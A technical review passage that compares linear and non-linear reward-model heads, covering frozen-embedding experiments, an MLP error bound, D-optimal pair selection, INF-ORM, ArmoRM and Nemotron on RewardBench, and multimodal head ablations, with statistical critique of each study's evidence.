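SWIFT also uses the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer, which may reflect how certain that model was, while EurusRM-7B has only the text. This extra information may explain more of SWIFT's lead than its linear form does. The experiments compare SWIFT with large language models, not with a small non-linear network on the same hidden states, so they don't show whether the linear form reduces accuracy.

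A reward model that used hidden states from only four layers of Llama 3.1 8B had about 33,000 parameters and averaged 74.5% on the three mathematics datasets, compared with 74.6% for one that used all the layers.

A linear reward model may not predict human preferences as well as it predicts correctness. Correctness is a single property, and its labels contain almost no annotator error. A person's choice can depend on accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, and on how much each matters for the particular question, which is harder for a weighted sum to capture.

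### Networks and boosted trees on Gemma embeddings

For *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models*, Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with non-linear reward models, the largest set on frozen embeddings. They generated responses with Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3 8B and a fine-tuned version of each. The prompts came from the Helpful part of HH-RLHF, which contains requests for help, and the Harmless part, which tests whether an assistant avoids harmful answers. Gemma 2B turned each response into an embedding of 2,048 numbers.

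Sun and colleagues labelled these responses with an existing reward model instead of human annotators, and treated its scores as the truth. To imitate human error, they made the labels less reliable for pairs with similar scores. The probability of a correct label was σ(q · |difference in scores|), and raising q from 0.5 to 10 lowered the error rate from 38% to 5%. The number of labelled pairs ranged from 5,000 to 40,000.

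They compared three reward models:

- a three-layer MLP with the Bradley–Terry loss;
- an MLP of the same form, trained to classify each response separately as a winner or a loser;
- LightGBM, trained on the same classification task.

The classifiers score each response by its log-odds of winning. This is a reasonable substitute for the reward because a response with a higher reward wins against more opponents. Each pair contains a winning and a losing response to the same prompt, so a feature that describes only the prompt doesn't help predict the label.

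Sun and colleagues used each reward model to select the best of 500 responses to each prompt, then measured how much the selected responses' proxy scores improved on the base model's. The classifiers generally did better and declined less as the labels became noisier, but the Bradley–Terry network was ahead when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong.

Sun and colleagues compared training objectives and two types of non-linear model but did not include a linear baseline, so their results don't show whether the hidden layers improved the reward model. They say the MLP was the only option because the Bradley–Terry loss needs one set of weights for both responses. A linear model also meets that requirement, so they could have used one as a baseline.

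The advantage of classification may not extend to linear models. Kirin found that a linear probe was 61.5% accurate on human labels when trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and 60.8% accurate when trained to classify single replies, a difference that could be due to chance. With the hidden states from all four passes, the Bradley–Terry probe was 1.3 points more accurate (interval 0.3 to 2.3). The two probes also differed slightly in regularisation, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the loss.

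Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotator compare responses to different prompts. This improved the reward models substantially, especially when the responses to a single prompt were similar in quality. Responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, and the annotator makes fewer mistakes when the difference is larger. With q = 1 and normally distributed differences, it labels about 67% of pairs correctly if the differences have a standard deviation of 1, and about 78% if it is 2.

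The same benefit may not appear with human annotators. The simulated annotator's reliability depends only on the difference in score between two answers, not on whether they answer the same question. For a person, deciding whether a recipe is better than a piece of legal advice is harder and less well defined than comparing two recipes.

The proxy labels also help the reward models in other ways. Every response has a single true score, and the labels follow the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, so the assumptions behind the loss hold by construction. The scores come from a trained neural network, so they may be easier for another network to reproduce than human judgement. The same proxy also grades the selected responses, so a good result means agreement with the proxy.

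### Frozen embeddings against fine-tuned language models

In *Reusing Embeddings*, Sun and colleagues also compared the performance of the four reward models they timed: the MLP and LightGBM on frozen Gemma 2B embeddings, and fine-tuned GPT-2 and Gemma 2B. A proxy annotator labelled between 500 and 10,000 pairs and mislabelled about 5%, 30%, 40% or 45% of them.

The small models beat fine-tuned GPT-2 in every setting. This probably reflects the quality of the embeddings, since Gemma 2B is a newer and more capable language model than GPT-2. The comparison with fine-tuned Gemma 2B is more informative, because both reward models start from the same pretrained weights:

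| Setting | Small models on frozen embeddings, compared with fine-tuned Gemma 2B |
|---|---|
| Harmless | about equal |
| Helpful, accurate and plentiful labels | worse |
| Very noisy labels | equal or better |
| Few labels | equal or better |

On Helpful, the small models with hidden layers or decision trees were still less accurate than the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning captured useful information that the small models could not extract from the original embeddings. The results may differ between the tasks because pretraining already separates harmful from harmless text well, while helpfulness depends on details of the question. The experiments don't test this explanation.

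A large model can learn little from very noisy labels. If the errors affected all pairs equally, a label with a 45% error rate would carry about 0.007 bits of information, compared with 0.71 bits at 5%. Ten thousand of the noisy labels would then carry about as much information as a hundred of the better ones. In the simulation the errors fall mostly on close pairs, so the noisy labels are somewhat more informative than this, but they still carry little information. A small model with fixed features has fewer ways to fit the errors, and its results varied less from run to run.

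Because training takes so little compute, Sun and colleagues could also test ensembles. Averaging the scores of ten reward models improved the selected responses, most of all when the labels were noisy, and the trees gained more than the MLPs. An average of networks or trees can be a function that none of them could represent alone, whereas an average of ten linear rewards is still a linear reward, with the average of their weight vectors as its own.

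Again, there was no linear baseline. Sun and colleagues mention linear models on embeddings as a topic for future research and concede that cheaper computing could make frozen embeddings unnecessary.

### An error bound for networks

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* also contains a theorem about MLP reward models on fixed embeddings. Sun and colleagues prove that with enough comparisons, the network's predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The error measure is the average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities to the predicted ones, with the logarithm of their ratio capped at B so that a single extreme prediction can't make it infinite. The bound is

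error ≤ C · B · L · log²(n) · φ

φ = 2^([(1+α)β + (3+α)d] / [(1+α)β + d]) · n^(−(1+α)β / [(1+α)β + d])

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of entries in the embedding, L the depth of the network and C a constant whose value the theorem does not give. The other two symbols describe the true reward:

- β measures how smooth it is (and has nothing to do with the KL penalty of the same name). At β = 2, its slope can change only at a limited rate.
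- α, between 0 and 1, measures how rarely the true preference probabilities come close to 0 or 1. At α = 0, there is no restriction.

The power of n determines how much additional data helps. With α = 0, β = 2 and the 2,048 entries of a Gemma 2B embedding, the power is −2/2,050, or about −0.001. Quadrupling the data from 10,000 to 40,000 pairs then lowers φ by 0.14%. To halve φ, a developer would need about 10^308 times as many pairs.

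The rest of the bound grows with n, because it contains log²(n) and the theorem requires a depth that increases at least in proportion to log(n). The whole bound therefore rises at first and falls only beyond a certain number of comparisons. The table shows how strongly that number depends on d, again with α = 0, β = 2 and L growing as log(n).

| Dimensions d | Power of n | Change in φ with four times the data | Comparisons needed before the whole bound falls |
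|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | −0.001 | −0.14% | about 10^1335 |
| 50 | −0.04 | −5% | about 10^34 |
| 10 | −0.17 | −21% | 66 million |
| 2 | −0.5 | −50% | about 400 |

The bound is also too large to be informative at realistic sizes. For 10,000 comparisons and 2,048 dimensions, φ alone is 7.9. Multiplying it by log²(n) and by B, which must be at least 2, gives more than 1,300, before including the factors C and L. A model that gives every pair a probability of one half has an error of at most log 2, or 0.693, so unless C is tiny, the theorem allows a trained network to do worse than that model.

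The networks in the experiments don't meet its conditions either. Up to a constant, every hidden layer needs at least n·φ units, which is about 79,000 for 10,000 comparisons, while the MLP in *Reusing Embeddings* has 256 units per hidden layer.

The theorem is so weak because it covers every reward function with limited curvature, and a function of 2,048 variables can bend in very many ways. In practice, reward models on these embeddings improved as the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000, so the true reward probably depends mainly on far fewer dimensions. The other experiments also suggest this. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 components to predict correctness, and Kirin's linear probe did slightly better with 512 components than with all 2,048 numbers. If a developer compresses the embeddings first and the reward depends only on the resulting components, d in the bound becomes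 the number of components. But even with 50 components, the bound is useless for any real dataset.

If the true reward is linear in the embedding, a linear reward model has a much better guarantee than a network. Under the bound by Zhu and colleagues, four times the data halves the error in the weights, even with 2,048 features. A network doesn't need the linearity assumption, but the theorem gives no useful estimate of how much data it needs.

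Converting an error in a probability p into an error in the score difference means dividing by p(1 − p), which multiplies the error by 4 at p = 0.5 and by about 100 at p = 0.99. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude from the theorem that annotators should compare responses that are fairly close in reward.

### Choosing which pairs to label

The same quantity, p(1 − p), appears in methods that select the most useful pairs for annotation. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, start from the linear case, for which statisticians worked out the theory long ago. Let δ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses and p the predicted probability that the annotator prefers one of them. The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely a set of comparisons determines the weights:

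M = sum over pairs of p(1 − p) · δδᵀ

A pair contributes more when its two responses have very different features and when the outcome is hard to predict. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for a predicted tie and 0.045 when the scores differ by 3.

D-optimal design selects the batch that maximizes the determinant of M, which minimizes overall uncertainty about the weights. Suppose a reward has two features and the budget allows two pairs, both predicted ties. If both pairs differ by (1, 0), the determinant is zero because neither label gives information about the second weight. If one pair differs by (1, 0) and the other by (0, 1), the determinant is 0.0625, so the method selects this batch over the first.

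This theory needs a linear model, but the reward models in the study are MLPs with three hidden layers. Shen and colleagues treat the output of the last hidden layer as the feature vector. The score is a weighted sum of these outputs, so the formula for M applies if the earlier layers stay fixed. Each round of labelling then has four steps:

1. They draw 500 prompts and assemble about 20,000 candidate pairs from stored responses.
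2. The current network computes the last-layer features and the predicted probability for each pair.
3. The selection method picks between 125 and 1,000 pairs, and the annotator labels them.
4. They retrain all the layers on every label collected so far.

Retraining changes the features, so a batch that was optimal for the old network may not be optimal for the new one. This problem comes from applying a linear method to a non-linear model. D-optimal selection gave better results with smaller batches, which allow the features to be updated more often.

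Checking every possible batch would take far too long, so Shen and colleagues calculate how much the determinant would change if each pair's weight in M fell slightly, and keep the pairs with the largest change. This means ranking the pairs by p(1 − p) · δᵀM⁻¹δ, with M computed from all the candidates. Because the method scores each pair separately, two almost identical pairs can both end up in the batch.

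The comparison covered eight selection methods on the Helpful and Harmless prompts, with responses from three language models and labels from a proxy annotator. One method chooses pairs with predicted probabilities near one half, and another chooses those with the largest predicted difference in score. The measures were best-of-500 and the rank correlation with the proxy's scores. D-optimal selection and a version that accounts for earlier labels performed best and varied least between runs.

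All eight methods trained networks, so the experiments don't show whether a linear reward would have learned as much from the same labels. Shen and colleagues suspect that last-layer selection works because the embeddings are already close to linear features. The width of the hidden layers made little difference, which supports this explanation. But the last layer's features come from a network trained on the labels, and such a network can produce nearly linear features even from embeddings that lack them.

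A better test would fit a linear reward directly to the embeddings, select pairs with the same formula and compare the results. It would need no new embeddings and very little computing time. Kirin's 2.3-point lead for a network over a linear reward suggests that human preferences are nearly, but not fully, linear in the embeddings, although that result comes from a different backbone and from pairs that were not selected to be informative.

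## Two text reward models with non-linear parts: INF-ORM and ArmoRM

Published reward models rarely allow a comparison as direct as Kirin's, because their developers usually change the data, the loss and the architecture together. It is therefore hard to tell what the non-linear parts contribute to INF-ORM and ArmoRM, two text reward models that ranked first or close to first on RewardBench in 2024. INF-ORM adds a non-linearity to the reward head, between the last hidden state and the score. ArmoRM has a small non-linear network that uses the prompt's hidden state to set the weights of 19 linear scores.

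RewardBench has 2,985 preference pairs in four main categories. Chat pairs a good response with a bad one, and Chat Hard pairs a great response with a good one. Safety tests whether the reward model prefers a refusal when the request is unsafe, and Reasoning tests whether it prefers correct mathematics and code. The overall score is the mean of the four category accuracies.

### INF-ORM's hidden layer

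INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B takes the hidden state h at the last token, which has 8,192 numbers, and computes

r = v · ReLU(Wh + c) + b

The hidden layer is as wide as h. In its published code, INF also shows the usual linear head, which this one replaced.

INF changed the loss too. It started from a public collection of 80,000 preference pairs by Skywork, another developer of reward models, and had GPT-4o judge how much better each chosen response was. The answer sets a number d for the pair, and the loss becomes

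loss = −α · d · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

where α is a constant. The gradient of each pair is therefore d times as large as before. INF first used d = 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", then changed the values to 1, 3 and 10 and reports that this worked better. With d = 10, a "much better" pair that the model already ranks correctly by 3 points still has a gradient factor of 0.47 (leaving out α). That is almost as much as the 0.5 of a "slightly better" pair with tied scores, so training keeps returning to the clear-cut cases.

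Finally, INF trained two models and averaged their weights. The last row of the table is for NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward ("Nemotron 70B" from here on), which uses the same backbone.

| Reward model | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM, one run | 94.3 | 96.1 | 88.2 | 94.6 | 98.2 |
| INF-ORM, another run | 94.4 | 95.5 | 90.8 | 93.0 | 99.1 |
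| INF-ORM, averaged weights | 95.1 | 96.6 | 91.0 | 93.6 | 99.1 |
| Nemotron 70B | 94.1 | 97.5 | 85.7 | 95.1 | 98.1 |

The category scores for the run reported at 94.4 average 94.6, so one of INF's figures must be slightly off. The averaged model ranked first on RewardBench in December 2024, according to INF's own test with the official script.

Averaging the weights of two networks with a hidden layer fails when their hidden units are in a different order, as in the two-unit network. This could have happened to INF-ORM's head if the two runs had started from different random weights. The good result suggests that they started from the same weights, though INF doesn't say so.

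### Nemotron 70B and its linear head

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of Nemotron 70B. The model's head is a single linear layer that maps the hidden state at the end of the response to one number, so all of the model's non-linearity is in the backbone. NVIDIA reports that it scored 94.1 on RewardBench, the highest score as of 1 October 2024.

INF-ORM is one point ahead, but the two models differ in much more than the head:

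| | INF-ORM | Nemotron 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward head | two layers with a ReLU | one linear layer |
| Preference pairs for training | about 80,000 | 6,766 |
| Source of the strength labels | GPT-4o | usually three to five people per pair |
| Weight of a pair in the loss | 1, 3 or 10 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Starting point | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | the same model after training on helpfulness ratings |
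| Change to the weights after training | average of two runs | extrapolation |

Several of these differences can move the score by a point or more. Zhilin Wang and colleagues kept the same backbone and linear head and gained 2.6 points by changing the rest of the training recipe. The plain Bradley–Terry loss gave 91.5, and weighting the pairs by strength of preference raised this to 92.7. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised it to 93.7. Extrapolation, which moves the weights further in the direction in which the last stage of training changed them, raised it to 94.1.

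The comparison also depends on how the two teams adjusted the weights after training. A single run of INF-ORM leads the finished Nemotron by only 0.2 or 0.3 points, and would lead by 0.6 or 0.7 without Nemotron's extrapolation. Zhilin Wang and colleagues also evaluated four checkpoints per training run and reported the one with the best RewardBench score, which tends to inflate the result a little.

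The category scores suggest that INF-ORM's lead over Nemotron comes from its training data. INF-ORM is ahead by 5.3 points on Chat Hard and by 1.0 on Reasoning, but behind on Chat and Safety. Without Chat Hard, Nemotron would have the higher average. Part of Chat Hard uses GPT-4's judgements as the correct answers. NVIDIA's team compared Nemotron with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a reward model trained on an earlier version of the Skywork pairs. The two were within 2.2 points of each other on the subsets with human labels, but Nemotron was 10.8 to 19.2 points behind on those with GPT-4 labels. This is probably because some of the Skywork pairs also use GPT-4's judgements, so a model trained on them learns GPT-4's preferences.

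INF-ORM's pairs come from the same collection, and GPT-4o supplied its strength labels. Its lead on Chat Hard may therefore have the same cause, though INF doesn't break that category down by subset.

The hidden layer may still have helped. Testing this would require training the same backbone on the same pairs with the original linear head, and INF reports no score for such a run.

### How ArmoRM weights its 19 scores

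*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) presents ArmoRM, a reward model designed for people to inspect. Wang, Xiong and colleagues worried about reward models that favour long answers without anybody noticing, so ArmoRM computes a separate score for each of 19 labelled qualities, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, safety, verbosity and code readability.

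The backbone comes from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 8B and stays frozen throughout. On top of it, a linear layer maps the last hidden state h, with 4,096 numbers, to the 19 scores:

s = Ah

Haoxiang Wang and colleagues fitted A by least-squares linear regression from stored embeddings to ratings of individual responses from eight datasets. The regression ran on a CPU.

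Most of the scores turned out to rise with verbosity. To counter this, each score gets a penalty,

s′_i = s_i − λ_i · s_verbosity

with λ_i chosen so that s′_i has no rank correlation with verbosity on the UltraFeedback dataset. This holds on average for that dataset only, so on other prompts an adjusted score can still favour longer answers.

The last step combines the adjusted scores:

R(x, y) = g_1(x) · s′_1 + … + g_19(x) · s′_19

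A gate computes the weights g_i(x). It is a network with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units and about 6.3 million parameters. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, which the backbone already computes when it processes the prompt and response. A final softmax ensures that the 19 weights are non-negative and sum to 1.

The gate depends only on the prompt, so two responses to the same prompt get the same weights. Collect these weights and the verbosity penalties into one vector k(x). The formula then becomes

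R = k(x) · s = (Aᵀk(x)) · h

For a fixed prompt, this is a linear head with the weight vector Aᵀk(x). It is linear in both the 19 scores and the last hidden state. It is not linear across prompts, because k(x) and the scores it multiplies both change.

For example, suppose responses are scored on safety and helpfulness. A prompt about dangerous chemicals gets weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a mathematics question gets 0.1 and 0.9. Each prompt has a cautious response and a thorough one, and each type of response has the same two scores under both prompts.

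| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | R, chemicals | R, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| Thorough | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The cautious response scores higher than the other response on the chemicals prompt and lower on the mathematics question. With fixed weights, its score minus the other's would be 0.5 times the safety weight minus 0.6 times the helpfulness weight on both prompts, so no fixed weights can produce both rankings.

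However, the 19 scores come from a backbone that processes the prompt together with the response. The helpfulness score of a refusal can therefore be high for a dangerous request and low for a harmless one, even before the gate has any effect. Experiments are needed to measure how much the gate adds to this.

### Training the gate

With the backbone and A frozen, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues trained the gate on ten datasets of preference pairs. Write δ_i for the chosen response's lead on quality i and Δ for its lead in R. If a_i is the gate's output for quality i before the softmax, then

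∂Δ/∂a_i = g_i · (δ_i − Δ)

A training step therefore raises the weights of the qualities where the chosen response's lead is larger than its overall lead, and lowers the other weights. If people choose the safer response whenever the prompt is about chemicals, the gate learns to weight safety heavily on such prompts.

The loss multiplies Δ by a trainable factor that starts at 100, because the differences in R are tiny. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of the internals of reward models, measured typical differences of 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM, against 4 to 10 for a Skywork model with a single score. At its starting value, the factor raises the predicted probability for a difference of 0.02 from 50.5% to 88%. Developers who train a policy on R also have to allow for this scale, because a KL penalty suited to the Skywork model would far outweigh ArmoRM's reward.

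The penalties can make the final weights negative, even though the gate's outputs are never negative. In ArmoRM's model card, Haoxiang Wang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that asks for synonyms of "beautiful". The three largest weights in magnitude are 0.20 for code complexity, −0.11 for verbosity and 0.08 for following instructions. Code complexity seems irrelevant to a question about vocabulary, so its weight suggests that the labels are not a reliable guide to why a response scores well.

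### Whether the labels can be trusted

Each ArmoRM score is labelled with the quality whose ratings it was fitted to, but it may also respond to other things. In the model card's example, the predictions for the five qualities from the HelpSteer dataset are 2.8, 2.9, 3.5, 1.4 and 1.3, and the human ratings are 3, 3, 4, 2 and 2. The order is about right, but one response is little evidence of whether the scores can distinguish the qualities.

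This is difficult because good responses tend to be good in several ways at once. If the honesty and truthfulness scores almost always rise and fall together, the gate can shift weight from one to the other with hardly any effect on R. A large weight on honesty is then weak evidence that the honesty score determined the ranking.

Ordinary preference pairs can't settle this either, because people may have chosen a response for its clarity, and then even a perfect safety score could be right on only half of the pairs. A better test uses pairs whose human ratings differ in one quality and nearly agree on the others, and checks whether the score for that quality predicts the difference better than the other 18 scores do. HelpSteer2, the dataset behind Nemotron, has separate ratings for five qualities, so it would allow this test for those five.

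### What the gate contributes to accuracy

The Bradley–Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone scores 83.6 on RewardBench, and ArmoRM scores 89.0. Both figures include a fifth category of older test sets at half weight. Without it, the scores are 84.7 and 90.8. Most of the gain comes from Chat Hard, where the score rises from 65.1 to 76.8, and Reasoning, where it rises from 86.4 to 97.3, while the Chat score falls by 2.5 points.

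Since the backbone is frozen, ArmoRM achieved this with the same hidden states as the older head, which did not make full use of the information in them. Haoxiang Wang and colleagues credit the design as a whole, including the gate. But the new parts were also trained on eight datasets of ratings and ten of preferences, and the verbosity penalty may have helped too.

The main results don't compare the gate with fixed weights, so they don't isolate its effect. That comparison would have taken very little compute. With stored embeddings, a logistic regression with 19 parameters can find the best fixed weights for the 19 scores, and the result would be an ordinary linear head.

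NVIDIA tested a model without a gate. It predicts five qualities with a linear layer and combines them in a sum with fixed weights. It scored 92.4, while a model trained to predict only helpfulness scored 93.0. Extra labelled scores therefore do not guarantee higher accuracy when their weights are fixed. It remains unknown whether weights that depend on the prompt would have changed this.

*reward-lens* offers indirect evidence that the gate has an effect. It traced how the score difference between two responses builds up over the backbone's layers, using 200 pairs for most of the qualities tested. In the Skywork model, the difference reached half its final size at about 90% of the depth for every quality. In ArmoRM, this happened earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. The paper attributes this to the prompt-dependent gate, which is plausible because each prompt has its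 own weight vector. But ArmoRM's linear layer was fitted to a frozen backbone trained for a different head, which could produce a similar pattern without a gate.

### Larger effects from the backbone and the objective

Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, measured how much the choice of backbone matters. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10 billion parameters, all with a linear head and HelpSteer2 data. They trained each backbone in two ways. The first was regression on ratings of five qualities, followed by a search for the best fixed weights for combining them. The second used the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs.

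With regression, Gemma 2 9B scored 88.1 on RewardBench and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 83.2. Scores for backbones with at least 6 billion parameters ranged from 72.2 to 88.1. The paper's headline gains of 3% to 14% over Llama models of similar size are relative, so Gemma's lead of 4.9 points is a gain of 5.9%.

The backbone's earlier training matters as much as its model family. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.9 with pretraining alone, while the Instruct version, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions, scored 83.2.

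The table puts these effects beside those of INF-ORM and ArmoRM, all in points on the four main categories of RewardBench.

| Comparison | Difference | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM against Nemotron 70B | 1.0 | data, loss, starting point, treatment of the weights |
| Nemotron's final recipe against the plain Bradley–Terry loss | 2.6 | nothing in the architecture |
| ArmoRM against the model that supplied its backbone | 6.1 | data, objective, verbosity penalty |
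| Gemma 2 9B against Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.9 | only the backbone and its learning rate |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct against the pretrained version | 10.3 | only the backbone's earlier training and the learning rate |
| Regression against Bradley–Terry, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 14.5 | form of the labels, number of epochs |

The 14.5 points in the last row probably overstate how much the objective matters. Ahrabian and colleagues saw a lot of overfitting and instability when they trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on fewer than 7,000 pairs. On the 70-billion-parameter backbone, NVIDIA's team got nearly the same score with both objectives, 93.0 for regression and 92.7 for the Bradley–Terry loss weighted by strength of preference. The choice of objective seems to matter far more for a small backbone trained on little data.

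Even so, a different backbone or training recipe can easily produce a one-point lead between two separately developed models. ArmoRM's gain is larger, but the model is first trained by regression on ratings, the same kind of objective that did so well on small backbones in the study by Ahrabian and colleagues. Much of the gain could come from this stage rather than from the gate.

### Results on RewardBench 2

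The 2024 RewardBench rankings are now mainly of historical interest. The best models scored around 95, which left little room to tell them apart, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin et al., 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% accuracy instead of 50%. The new categories include factual accuracy, following precise instructions such as avoiding a certain letter, and questions with several equally good answers.

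INF-ORM scored 76.5 in their June 2025 table, tied with Claude Opus 4 for ninth place. It got 96.4% on safety but only 69.9% on mathematics and 41.9% on precise instructions. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B led with 84.1, and its backbone has about a ninth as many parameters as INF-ORM's. Neither ArmoRM nor Nemotron 70B is among the table's top 21 models, the lowest of which scored 72.5.

Malik and colleagues also trained a reward model on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, INF-ORM's backbone, probably with the standard linear head. It scored 76.1, 0.4 points below INF-ORM. The two models scored the same on mathematics and precise instructions, but INF-ORM was 8.0 points better on safety and 7.2 points worse on factual accuracy. Such large differences in opposite directions are more likely to come from the training data than from one extra layer.

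## Experiments that change only the reward head

To measure what a hidden layer adds, developers have to train the same backbone on the same data with different heads. Zhang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues ran such ablations on reward models that judge answers about images and videos. Both teams put the non-linearity between the last hidden state and the score, and trained the backbone along with the head. Both got their best results from a two-layer head with SiLU, which beat a linear head by 5.3 points in Zhang and colleagues' study and by 0.8 in Yang and colleagues' study.

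### Seven heads on Qwen2.5-VL

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with each of seven reward heads on about 200,000 preference pairs. They tested the reward models on VL-RewardBench, which has pairs about general questions, hallucinations (claims that the image does not support) and reasoning, and on the much smaller MM-RLHF-RewardBench. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent.

| Head | VL-RewardBench, overall | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | MM-RLHF-RewardBench |
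|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 71.2 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 64.5 | 87.1 |
| Two layers, no activation | 71.7 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 66.3 | 90.0 |
| Two layers, Tanh | 74.8 | 78.9 | 76.7 | 64.5 | 90.1 |
| Two layers, SiLU | 76.5 | 79.1 | 79.7 | 67.9 | 92.9 |
| Three layers, SiLU | 71.4 | 77.3 | 67.2 | 67.6 | 90.6 |
| Four layers, SiLU | 69.1 | 76.9 | 63.4 | 65.4 | 88.2 |
| Five layers, SiLU | 73.5 | 78.3 | 73.2 | 66.7 | 88.8 |

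The two-layer head without an activation function controls for parameter count. It has many more weights than the linear head, but it can still only compute a weighted sum of the hidden state. On VL-RewardBench it gains 0.5 points over the linear head, and SiLU adds another 4.8, so nearly all of the improvement comes with the non-linearity. On MM-RLHF-RewardBench, the extra layer and SiLU each add 2.9 points.

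An extra linear layer can affect accuracy because it changes the path that training takes. Write the head as r = v · Wh, which gives the same scores as a linear head with weights u = Wᵀv. A small step of gradient descent on v and W changes u by about

−η · (WᵀW + |v|²·I) · ∇loss

where ∇loss is the gradient with respect to u and I is the identity matrix. A plain linear head would change by −η · ∇loss. If W and v are single numbers, the factor in brackets is w² + v². With both at 0.1 it is 0.02, so u moves fifty times more slowly than in a linear head, and with both at 2 it moves eight times faster. The extra layer thus works like a different learning rate, one that shifts as the weights grow. Optimizers such as Adam rescale the gradients, so the exact factor differs in practice. A gain from this layer could disappear if the linear head had a better learning rate.

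The linear head scores lowest on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, but on VL-RewardBench the four-layer head scores 2.1 points below it. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the linear head gives the worst results therefore holds only on the first benchmark. Accuracy also changes irregularly with depth, falling from two layers to four and rising again with five. The four SiLU heads average 72.6, only 1.4 points above the linear head, so the case for a hidden layer depends heavily on the two-layer result.

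Most of the two-layer SiLU head's gain over the linear head comes from hallucination pairs. The category scores in the paper are consistent with 484 general, 448 hallucination and 318 reasoning pairs, or 1,250 in total. By these counts, the SiLU head gets 66 more pairs right, of which 55 are hallucination pairs, 11 are reasoning pairs and none are general. Across the seven heads, accuracy varies by 16 points on hallucination pairs and by less than 4 points on each of the other two categories.

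Perhaps many of the hallucination pairs share a cue that the model learns in one training run but not in another. If so, dozens of pairs can switch from wrong to right together, and the 448 pairs provide less evidence than 448 independent pairs would.

### Chance and repeat runs

On 1,250 pairs, an accuracy of 71.2% has a standard error of 1.3 points. If the two heads make independent errors, the 5.3-point gain has a standard error of about 1.8 points and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 9 points. The interval is probably narrower because both heads were tested on the same pairs. The choice of test pairs alone is unlikely to explain the gain over the linear head, but it could easily explain SiLU's 1.7-point lead over Tanh.

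MM-RLHF-RewardBench gives weaker evidence. The scores in the paper fit 170 pairs, of which the linear head gets 148 right and the two-layer SiLU head 158. How much these 10 pairs mean depends on how many individual verdicts changed:

- If SiLU corrected 10 errors and made no new ones, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 500 times.
- If it corrected 20 errors and made 10 new ones, it would arise about once in 10 times.

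The benchmark also has a stricter measure, which counts a sample as correct only if the reward model ranks all its pairs correctly. The scores are consistent with a total of 46 samples, of which the SiLU head gets 37 right and the two-layer head without an activation function gets 33.

These calculations account only for uncertainty from the choice of test pairs, not for variation between training runs. Zhang and colleagues don't mention repeating any runs, and they describe a learning-rate search only for their final model, not for each head.

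Two of the paper's other experiments, on training data and on backbones, appear to include the same configuration (Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the default data and a two-layer SiLU head). The three results on MM-RLHF-RewardBench are 152, 158 and 159 correct pairs. The lowest is one pair below the result for the two-layer head without an activation function. On VL-RewardBench, the results range from about 76 to 80. If these are repeats, two runs with the same head can differ by about 4 points, which is most of the gain attributed to SiLU.

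Another result in the paper would remove the gain altogether, but it is probably mislabelled. In a comparison with reward models that write out their judgements, Zhang and colleagues describe the standard model as having a linear head. This model averages 75.6 over the three VL-RewardBench categories, the same as the two-layer SiLU head and well above the 70.3 of the linear head in the ablation. However, its three category scores are identical to those of a default run in the data experiment, so it probably has the SiLU head.

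A few repeat runs with different seeds would show whether the gain is real. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, three runs per head give the difference between heads a standard error of 1.6 points, which is small enough to confirm a gain of 5 points. This takes six runs in total, one fewer than the original ablation. Confirming a gain of 0.8 points would take about 50 runs per head.

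### Six heads on Molmo2

Yang and colleagues compared a linear head with five MLP heads on Molmo2-4B. Each MLP head maps the last hidden state, a vector of 2,560 numbers, to the score through 1,024 hidden units. They trained the backbone's language model with LoRA and froze its image encoder. All six runs used the same 73,000 samples and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴. The reward model scores all the responses to a prompt jointly, in one sequence.

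GELU and SELU, two of the activation functions tested, resemble ReLU but let some negative values through. On the two MR²Bench benchmarks, the reward model has to pick the best of four responses, so guessing gives 25%. The other four benchmarks use pairs of responses.

| Benchmark | Size | SiLU | Linear | ReLU | GELU | SELU | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-RewardBench | 1,250 | 62.1 | 62.0 | 61.5 | 60.4 | 59.6 | 69.1 |
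| Multimodal RewardBench | 5,000 | 73.8 | 73.8 | 74.5 | 74.2 | 72.5 | 70.3 |
| MM-RLHF-RewardBench | 170 | 88.8 | 88.2 | 88.8 | 91.8 | 91.2 | 73.5 |
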